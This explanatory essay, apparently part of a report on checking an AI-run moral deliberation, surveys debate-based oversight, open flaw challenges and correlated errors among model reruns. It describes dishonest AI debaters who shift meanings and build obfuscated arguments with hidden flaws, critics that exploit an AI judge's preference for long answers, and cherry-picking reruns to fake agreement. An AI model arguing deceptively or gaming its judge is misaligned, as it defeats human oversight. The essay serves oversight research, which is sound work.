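In the simplest arrangement, critics submit single flaws. For each flaw, the critic names a step, quotes what it relies on and explains what is wrong, and human reviewers decide whether the critic is right. This works well when the flaw is visible in one or two passages. It works less well for a complaint such as "nobody ever answered the objection that thresholds are arbitrary", because the reviewers can't search the record for an answer. In a debate, the second arrangement, an AI system defending the record can point to an answer, and an opposing AI system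 can reply that it is inadequate. The third arrangement is an open challenge, in which anyone may submit flaws and the organisers pay for those that reviewers confirm.

### How a debate narrows down to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say this has to be tested in each setting.

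One of their examples is a dispute about how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. A critic who thinks the defender's total is wrong asks for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too. The critic picks that half, the defender splits it again, and this repeats until they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check without counting any primes.

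A dispute about the deliberation could narrow in the same way. The conclusion might rest on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on down to the billion steps. The defender states the first ten claims and the critic disputes one, which leaves 100 million steps. The critic's second choice leaves 10 million, and the ninth leaves one. The judge reads at most 90 claims, which takes less than ten minutes if each is 20 words long.

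Real arguments are less tidy, and a long chain of reasoning has no branches. Irving and colleagues point out that the debaters can still cut a chain in two. The defender states what the first half established, and the critic chooses which half to dispute. Repeated halving narrows the dispute to a single step in 30 moves for a chain of a billion steps, or in 13 for the 5,000 steps the conclusion depends on.

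Nine moves are enough to find the flaw only under some demanding assumptions. Whenever a claim is false, one of the claims below it must be false, or the critic must be able to dispute the inference from them. At every level, the critic must know which branch contains the flaw, and the defender must stick to what it has already said. The human judge must get the last step right. The debaters must also be unable to fake the text they quote. Inclusion proofs ensure this for a published record. Irving and colleagues' experiment had a similar safeguard, because its two debaters could reveal only genuine pixels from an image of a handwritten digit. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when the debaters chose them.

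Later trials with human debaters were harder. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe dishonest debaters who made an ambiguous statement early on and decided later what it had meant, much as the meaning of the threshold changed in the running example. Their remedy is cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. Since the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, it can't choose the most convenient meaning.

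### Flaws that neither side can locate

Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for a different tactic, the obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors and splits this into two claims, that it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which would be able to factor RSA-2048.

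They think debate could probably cope with that example, because the trick is so easy to recognise. They were more worried by their debates about physics problems, where dishonest debaters seemed able to construct convincing obfuscated arguments for every question studied. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then repeats this many times. By the end, the debater either is defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to support a wrong answer. An honest opponent can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

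In moral philosophy, people often reject an argument because they find its conclusion absurd, even when they can't say which premise is false. A totalist might respond this way to the 5,000 load-bearing steps, as might a defender of the critical-level view to the case for totalism.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. That requires the argument to be fairly short, or to fail only if many steps are wrong. The running example does reasonably well by this standard, since the reviewers have time to check all 5,000 steps the conclusion depends on. If it depended on 5 million steps, they could check only 1.4 per cent of them, and an obfuscated argument might well convince them.

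### Two protocols for long arguments

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having the defender write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The critic examines all of it and names one faulty step, and the judge looks only at that step. If human judgements are consistent, the number needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than working through the argument once, and wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

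Having opponents look for flaws suits a deliberation better than many other uses of AI, because the record is already a written argument. But the critic has to predict accurately how people would judge any step, the people have to judge correctly, and the steps have to be small enough to check. The forum post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of the argument that people can check may be far too long to write out, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

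The 2023 paper has a second protocol for questions on which people disagree. In its example, a model reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the critic objects, human raters examine the study, and the model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The protocol requires that a small shift in the raters' opinions change the probability of reaching the conclusion by at most K times as much. The number of ratings is again independent of the argument's length, but even with K equal to 1, the published constants imply about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because the protocol has to detect differences of a sixth of a percentage point. A version that the researchers checked in Lean uses different constants. A practical version would need to accept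 a much rougher estimate and a weaker guarantee.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the critic doesn't have to locate the flaw. The defender splits a claim into parts, and the critic estimates the probability that each part is true. The defender then picks a part where it thinks the estimate is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that part. People judge the last part. If one of ten parts is false and nobody knows which, the critic can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The defender will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. After another split of the same kind, the error falls to about one point. The defender's rewards are proportional to these errors, so it gets very little reward for an argument with a flaw that nobody can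 locate.

The paper proves that a critic can prevent a dishonest defender from gaining on average, using computation comparable to the defender's. An honest defender can beat any critic if it knows the answer to every question that comes up in the argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. For example, if two-thirds of studies support a drug, most of the remaining studies will still support it even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless.

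An argument in which every step is essential is much less stable. If each of ten essential parts has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the whole can have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. This tenfold increase can recur at each of the nine levels in the running example, and the payoff that the theorem guarantees to an honest defender falls to about one ten-billionth. In practice, the critic could defeat a correct argument by expressing mild doubt everywhere. To do well under this protocol, the deliberation would need several separate lines of support for its conclusion. Splitting claims into fewer parts would also help, because the limit on the critic's computation rises about eightfold with each extra part.

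An earlier version of this theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's current authors found the error and fixed it.

### What happens with real judges

The first experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text argued for a right or a wrong answer to a question about it. Judges who hadn't read the full text did no better with these arguments than without them. A second study that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either.

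In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues showed that debates helped weaker judges reach the right answer when the AI debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters to win can also make judges more accurate. But a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and others found that when debaters had no private text, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly. The deliberation partly resembles both situations, because debaters can search a record that the judges haven't read, but quoting it won't settle whether a moral argument works.

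Two recent studies tested human judges who often started with false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged factual claims about the disease, in 448 sessions with two AI debaters and 448 with a single AI adviser, which argued for a randomly chosen answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across five experiments on ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants held a false general belief about the topic, which helps explain the low starting accuracy.

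| Study | Help given | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two debaters, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started with the right answer kept it in only 49 per cent of sessions when a single adviser argued for the wrong one. Reviewers should therefore never hear from a defender of the record without also hearing from an opponent.

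Debate helped in both studies, but accuracy of 57.6 per cent is only slightly better than chance. Judges in a deliberation would have an easier task if the debaters had narrowed the dispute to one step, though neither experiment tested this. Using more judges should also help. If 15 judges were each right 65 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority of them would be right about 89 per cent of the time. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because the judges would all have read the same persuasive speeches and their mistakes would not be independent. The judges should vote separately, since Carro and colleagues found that discussion after a debate left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62 to 63 per cent.

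AI judges are a poor substitute for now. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Critics can also learn to exploit an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. When critiques could be any length, they grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of 50 to 150 words largely solved this. With the limit, the model's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher than without a critic, and accuracy didn't decline with further training, as it did when there was no critic.

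Debates may become less reliable as the debaters improve. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people are more persuasive when they argue for the truth, but that this advantage is smaller for AI models, possibly because they are more persuasive in general. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger. The critic therefore needs to be about as capable as the models that wrote the record.

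### Disputes about values

Researchers could score the judges in all of these experiments because the questions had known answers. The question of whether adding a barely happy life makes a population better has no known answer, so an experiment can't show that debates about it lead judges to the truth.

People with opposing values can settle many disputes in a moral deliberation together, such as whether a reply misquotes totalism, whether a definition changed between two steps, or whether anyone answered an objection. Sometimes, though, a critic may trace a dispute to a premise with no further support, such as "Settlers should not make the population worse". If the critic simply rejects that premise, the judges should add it to a public list of disputed premises that the conclusion needs, rather than record a flaw. The people making the decision can then consider the premise themselves.

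The caffeine protocol suggests a way to handle premises that rest on intuition. The defender would predict what share of a broad panel would accept the premise, and a critic could challenge the prediction. If the defender predicts 80 per cent but only 55 per cent accept it, the record has overstated the premise's support. This test measures what people think, so a premise that 80 per cent accept could still be false, though on the Humean view of ethics what people think is closer to what matters.

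Debaters may also be less persuasive when they defend a view they don't hold. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found this in debates on subjective questions. If most models leaned towards the critical-level view, a model assigned to defend totalism might argue badly, and the judges might mistake its weak arguments for a weakness in totalism. Organisers should ask the models beforehand which view they favour, and let each side choose its own advocate. Having each model argue both sides would also show how much its leaning matters.

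### Rules for an open challenge

Research on debate offers little guidance on running a public challenge, so the details here are suggestions. The operator shouldn't appoint the critics, since it could choose weak ones. Instead, each school of thought that lost the deliberation should appoint a team. Each team should receive a fixed fee, a bonus for confirmed flaws, and the same access to the record and to computing power as the defenders. At least one team should accept the conclusion but doubt the argument for it, because opponents may concentrate on the premises they dislike. Critics who share the models' blind spots will miss the same flaws, which is a reason to include people from unrelated philosophical traditions.

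False alarms need a penalty, or people with AI models could submit millions of them. Barnes and Christiano had a similar problem with debaters who kept prolonging the argument, so they deducted a small part of a debater's score each time that debater chose what to discuss next. An open challenge could require a deposit that critics lose if reviewers reject their claim. With a deposit of £100 and a reward of £900, a submission with a 10 per cent chance of success breaks even on average. A deposit also deters honest critics who have little money, so everyone should get a few free submissions, and reviewers should refund the deposit when they disagree among themselves.

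The deposit must also allow for reviewers' mistakes. If they wrongly confirm one in every hundred bogus flaws, a £100 deposit is enough to deter bogus claims on a £900 reward, because each one earns £9 on average and loses £99. But a flaw that undermines the main conclusion might deserve £1 million, and then the deposit would have to exceed £10,000 to make bogus claims unprofitable. It would be better to have a second panel recheck every large claim. If the second panel made mistakes at the same rate, independently of the first, a deposit of about £100 would be enough.

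Submissions should be short, perhaps 150 words plus the quoted steps, given what happened when Kenton and colleagues let critics write as much as they liked. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that some sound criticisms need more space, so a critic with a complicated objection could apply for a longer hearing.

Critics need more than the 20 working days that reviewers get. A critic who spent ten minutes on each of the 5,000 load-bearing steps would need about 833 hours, or 139 days at six hours a day. A year would be more sensible, and there is little reason to hurry a decision about other star systems. Even a year may not be enough to find the subtlest flaws, given how long the gap in the classification of finite simple groups lasted. The organisers could stop paying for routine flaws after a year but keep offering the large rewards until people take the first irreversible step.

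A confirmed flaw doesn't necessarily invalidate the conclusion, because the operator may be able to repair the argument. The repaired steps should go into a new record with its own root, and critics should get more time to examine them. Otherwise the operator could replace a known flaw with an unexamined one on the last day.

### What an unsuccessful challenge shows

If nobody confirms a flaw in a step the conclusion depends on, either there was none or the critics missed it. Planted flaws can show how often critics miss one, as they can for reviewers and AI readers. Before the record becomes public, a coordinator gives each team of critics a copy with, say, 100 flaws added to such steps, and publishes a commitment to the list of flaws. The teams then search the copy as they would the real record. A planted flaw counts as found only if a critic reports it and the reviewers confirm it, so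 the measured miss rate includes flaws that critics report but reviewers wrongly reject.

Finding 80 of the 100 would give a catch rate of 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 72 to 88. The predictive value of a pass then follows from the formula used for the random sample. These figures assume that the record had a 50 per cent chance of being sound beforehand, and that an unsound record has one decisive flaw, or several so alike that critics find all or none of them:

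| Chance that the challenge exposes the flaw | Predictive value of a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 51.3% |
| 40% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 83.3% |
| 95% | 95.2% |

Even the second row is much better than the 50.02 per cent that a clean random sample of 72,000 steps would give against ten flaws. The figures apply only if the critics put as much effort into the real search as into the test. If the real search attracted only three unmotivated graduate students, its result would be weak evidence about the record, however well better teams had done on the planted flaws.

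Clumsy planted flaws are too easy to find, so some should come from people or AI systems rewarded for hiding them. These should include obfuscated arguments built with Barnes and Christiano's recipe. The coordinator should publish the share of each kind of flaw that critics find. If critics found 76 of 80 altered definitions but only one of 20 obfuscated arguments, a challenge that found nothing would be good evidence that no definition had been altered, but almost no evidence that the record contained no obfuscated argument.

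## What agreement among independent reruns shows

Sampling, tracing and public challenges all examine a single record. Reviewers can also commission reruns by systems that don't see that record. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so ten reruns that reach the same conclusion as the original don't settle the question. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they made their mistakes independently.

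### The case for trusting convergence

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. Nobody can check such answers directly, so the essay proposes looking at whether several models converge on the same ones. If the models were finding the truth, they should end up agreeing, and people could trust them on the subjects where they did.

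The essay's most detailed proposal comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for how much weight to give intuitions, simplicity and fit with the data. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. Then they would put moral questions to the most accurate system, or combine the views of the best few.

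Bentham's Bulldog raises some doubts about this. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers and never converge. Being right about morality might also require starting with the right intuitions, which good reasoning can't supply. The essay replies that philosophy may work like biology, where anyone competent enough can see that evolution is true.

Besides failing to converge, systems might converge on a mistake. The essay presents it as reassuring that AI systems will probably pick up many human intuitions from their training data. But if every system learns the same intuitions from the same texts, the systems may agree even if those intuitions are wrong.

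### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical argument for trusting agreement goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, answer a yes-or-no question, each with probability p of being right, and their mistakes are independent. Then:

```
chance that the majority is right = sum of C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)
                                    over every k greater than n/2
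```

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. If each rerun has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the majority of three reruns is right 89.6 per cent of the time, and the majority of nine is right 98 per cent of the time. As the number of reruns grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

The theorem also implies that when each rerun is more likely to be wrong than right, adding reruns makes the majority less likely to be right. If each rerun has a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of nine is right 27 per cent of the time. For a question about barely happy lives, nobody knows whether each rerun's chance of being right is above or below 50 per cent.

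Voting can still help when mistakes are only partly independent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three ways of using one model to identify members of the public who speak at council meetings. The three methods were 84.7, 85.2 and 86.7 per cent accurate, and a majority vote among them was 87.7 per cent accurate. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been about 94 per cent accurate.

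### Ten reruns that agree

Suppose ten reruns all conclude that settlers should reject the policy of creating as many barely happy minds as possible, and each rerun has an 80 per cent chance of being right. Each result favours that conclusion by 4 to 1, because a rerun is four times as likely to reach the conclusion if it is right (80 per cent) as if it is wrong (20 per cent). If the reruns are independent, these ratios multiply, so the ten results together favour the conclusion by 4^10, or about 1,000,000 to 1.

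Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that all ten runs simply share one answer, because they learned the same intuition or received the same slanted prompt. That shared answer is still right 80 per cent of the time. The probability that all ten runs recommend rejecting the policy is then:

```
                        if rejecting is right     if rejecting is wrong
shared answer           0.3 × 0.8    = 0.240      0.3 × 0.2    = 0.060
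independent answers     0.7 × 0.8^10 = 0.075      0.7 × 0.2^10 = 0.00000007
total                                  0.315                     0.060
```

The agreement now favours the answer by only about 5.3 to 1, which is hardly better than a single run. Even a small chance of a shared answer makes a large difference:

| Chance that all ten runs share one answer | Odds in favour of the answer | Probability that it is right, from a prior of 50% |
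|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 0.1% | 540 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 57 to 1 | 98.3% |
| 5% | 14 to 1 | 93.4% |
| 30% | 5.3 to 1 | 84.0% |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 80.0% |

Unanimity is a sign that the runs share something. Ten independent runs that are each right 80 per cent of the time would all agree only about 11 per cent of the time, so seeing them agree should raise the chance of a shared answer from 30 to 80 per cent. With the same 30 per cent starting chance, three agreeing runs favour their answer by about 9.1 to 1, which is stronger support than ten agreeing runs give. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites an earlier paper on this kind of effect, *Too good to be true* by Gunn and colleagues.

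A common-cause error is a mistake that several reruns make for the same reason. The 30 per cent in this example is invented, so reviewers need some idea of how often such errors really happen.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers tested a similar idea in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs give. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with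 one another. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran them all on the same million inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while the researchers' model of independent failure implies only about 126. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3.

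Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle they form at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others made.

People can make the same mistakes without communicating, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Suppose two programs each fail half the time on the hardest fifth of inputs and never on the rest. Each fails 10 per cent of the time overall. If their failures were independent, they would fail together 1 per cent of the time, but they fail together 5 per cent of the time.

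Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper claimed only that the programs did not fail independently on this problem and that an N-version system may be less reliable than the theory predicts. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a partial replication by Hatton also found no independence, although Hatton showed that several versions could still be usefully more reliable than one. Several reruns could probably also be usefully more reliable than one, even if they do not fail independently.

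### The effective number of reruns

The effective number of reruns is how many fully independent reruns would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand. If n reruns have an average correlation of r between their errors, it is:

```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

The denominator is the same correction reviewers use for steps sampled from one thread, and it comes from the variance of an average. If each run scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and each score has variance v, then the average of n independent scores has variance v/n. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r) times as large. The effective number is the number of independent runs whose average would have that same variance.

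If the correlation r between reruns is 0.5, twenty reruns count as about 1.9 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. If r is 0.1, twenty reruns count as about 6.9.

The effective number is a good guide to how much an average varies, but reviewers shouldn't use it to calculate the odds from a unanimous result. In the example with a 30 per cent chance of a shared answer, the correlation between runs is exactly 0.3, so ten runs count as 2.7. Raising 4 to the power of 2.7 gives odds of about 42 to 1, but the correct figure is 5.3 to 1. The two differ because the formula uses only the average correlation, and in this example all of the correlation comes from cases where every run gives the same answer.

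### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used the results of two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed among the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
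| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The figures in the last column are easy to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably exceed them too. The study also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using models from different companies reduced agreement only a little, by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face after allowing for other factors.

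Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure that compares the observed agreement with what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

```
similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
```

For example, two independent models that are each right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options will agree on about 65 per cent of them. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is about 0.42. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained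 little of this trend.

Both findings complicate Shulman's plan, because choosing the systems that do best on checkable questions may also mean choosing those most likely to make the same remaining mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective number for nine models from seven families. Tasks included deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. On three sets of 1,000 questions, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. In the first set, they were unanimous on 319 questions and right on 90.9 per cent of those, and all nine were wrong on 51 questions. If the models had been independent, the expected figures would have been 99.99 per cent and fewer than one question. When Kohli asked the models to reason in writing before answering, the effective number fell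 from 2.18 to 1.94, which is a concern for deliberations made up almost entirely of written reasoning.

Other recent studies have found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten AI judges count as 3.5 independent ones, and *SynthAVE* (2026) finds that 21 judges checking product labels count as about 2.6. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

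*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that agreement among different models can be a better guide to correct reasoning than software trained to score each step, provided that the models' errors differ enough. But it describes a "shared-error floor", the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer, and points out that no measure of agreement can detect such cases.

Moral questions have no answer key and can be answered in many ways, so evidence from open-ended questions might be more relevant. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 replies per request from each model. They turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means almost identical. Replies from different models to the same request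 averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Replies to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

That comparison makes the models look more alike than they are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the replies and found that two replies to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Some convergence remained, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5 per cent of the metaphors compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how varied human replies would be. Jiang and colleagues now say that their 0.1 to 0.2 is not a matched baseline. The evidence that models share ideas on open-ended questions is therefore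 weaker than the evidence that they share errors on tests.

### What a rerun can vary

Organisers can vary seven features of a rerun, and each removes a different shared cause:

| What changes | Shared cause it removes | What the reruns may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | An accident of wording early in one run | The model and everything it learned |
| Model family | One company's training methods | Public texts that every company uses |
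| Training data | A mistake or bias in particular texts | Intuitions found in nearly all human writing |
| Opening brief | A slanted or ambiguous statement of the question | The choice of question |
| Source documents | An error or gap in the reading list | What the models already believe |
| Order of questions | The influence of whatever came first | The questions themselves |
| Supervising team | The assumptions of those who choose prompts and drafts | The culture and education of both teams |

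Changing only the random seed is the easiest way to vary a rerun and probably the least useful. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that repeated answers from one model had almost perfectly correlated errors, so a vote among three of them was hardly better than one answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97, which would make ten reruns worth only 1.0 to 1.7 independent ones. Those experiments used short tasks, and seeds could matter more over a month of debate, where a chance remark might send the models in a new direction.

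Evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family make more similar errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a difference of only 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Changing the prompt also had mixed results. Rewording it left Kohli's effective number almost unchanged. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling or unusual metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of classifiable replies, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

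Changing the training data may be the most valuable change, but it is also the hardest, because the leading companies all train on much of the same public text. For a decision about settling other star systems, it might be worth training models from scratch on separate collections of text, perhaps drawn from different philosophical traditions. These models would probably be less capable than the best ones, so reviewers would have to weigh independence against capability.

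Testing every combination of two settings for each of the seven features would take 128 reruns. A standard experimental design called a fractional factorial needs only eight. Each setting appears in four of them, and each pair of settings for two different features appears together in two. If all eight reruns agree, none of the seven choices determined the answer by itself, at least between the settings tried. For the running example, eight simultaneous reruns would need 20,000 copies of a model for four weeks.

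The organisers also have to keep the reruns independent. If the first conclusion becomes famous, later models will learn it from news reports and philosophy blogs during training. The reruns should use models that have no internet access and whose training ended before anyone published the conclusion.

Finally, the organisers should announce the number of reruns and the exact question in advance, and publish every result. Otherwise an operator could secretly run 20, pick ten that rejected the policy, and present them as unanimous. If each rerun were as likely to reject the policy as to accept it, the chance of getting at least ten rejections would be 59 per cent. The question has to be exact because reruns may agree about the policy but disagree about the theory. For example, one might reject the policy because of a critical level of welfare, and another on the grounds that nobody has the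 right to create lives that are barely worth living, in which case only the first would support the critical-level view.

### Why these measurements may not apply to moral questions

To measure correlated errors, researchers need to know which answers are errors. If ten models agree about a moral question, nobody can tell from their answers whether they are all right or all making the same mistake. Kohli's study has a mild version of this problem, because a majority vote among people determined which answers counted as correct. When nine models unanimously disagreed with a narrow human majority, the models may sometimes have been right.

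Models also learn about morality differently from mathematics. Developers can reward correct answers in mathematics, which pushes models to converge on the truth. For moral questions, developers mostly train models to give answers that people find acceptable. If several companies want similar answers, their models' moral errors could be more correlated than their errors on tests. The moral errors could be less correlated if companies want different answers or if moral questions have fewer wrong answers that seem right.

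An average correlation can also mislead reviewers about a single question. In the central example, a correlation of 0.3 could mean that runs are somewhat alike on every question, or that they are identical on 30 per cent of questions and independent on the rest. Ten models trained only on ancient Greek texts, for example, might disagree about many things but all defend slavery. Reviewers care about one question, and they don't know whether the runs are independent on it.

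Even for questions with known answers, no realistic test could justify odds of 1,000,000 to 1. Ten independent runs would all be wrong on about one question in 10 million. By the rule of three, showing that unanimous mistakes are that rare would take about 29 million test questions with no unanimous mistakes. Butler and Finelli similarly argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to let engineers assume it.

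How much this matters depends partly on one's view of ethics. A moral realist has more reason than a Humean to worry about intuitions that all the models learned from people. But a Humean should still worry about intuitions that come from one company's training or a biased selection of texts.

### When agreement means more

Agreement is more informative when the likely shared causes would have pushed the reruns towards a different answer. Most people find it repugnant to fill a galaxy with barely happy lives, and models probably learn this reaction. Suppose again that there is a 30 per cent chance that all ten reruns share one answer, but that this answer now comes from the learned reaction and is "reject" 95 per cent of the time, whatever the truth is. Ten rejections then give odds of only about 1.3 to 1 in favour of rejecting the policy, while ten acceptances give odds of about 6 to 1 in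 favour of accepting it. If the learned reaction would produce "reject" 99 per cent of the time, the odds in favour of accepting after ten acceptances rise to 26 to 1.

A surprising conclusion could still come from a shared mistake of another kind, such as a plausible fallacy that every model repeats. Reviewers should therefore compare the reruns' dependency maps. If all ten conclusions rest on the same thought experiment, the reruns provide only one line of support.

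Opposed starting points help for a similar reason. The organisers could begin five reruns with models that favour totalism and five with models that favour the critical-level view. Suppose a rerun that starts from totalism ends there 90 per cent of the time if totalism is true and 60 per cent of the time if it is false. Ending with totalism then favours it by only 1.5 to 1, while abandoning it counts against it by 4 to 1. So if all ten reruns end with the critical-level view, the five that changed sides provide most of the evidence. Organisers should choose models that favour totalism without being told to, because a model told to play a totalist may drift back to the view it held all along.

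People could also do one or more of the reruns. Kohli estimates that panels of people have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the AI panels, though this estimate treats the people as interchangeable. A group of philosophers from several traditions could not work through a billion steps, but they could spend a year on the same question without seeing any of the records. Their errors would overlap with the models', since the models learned from human writing, but the philosophers would not share a company's training methods or an operator's prompts.

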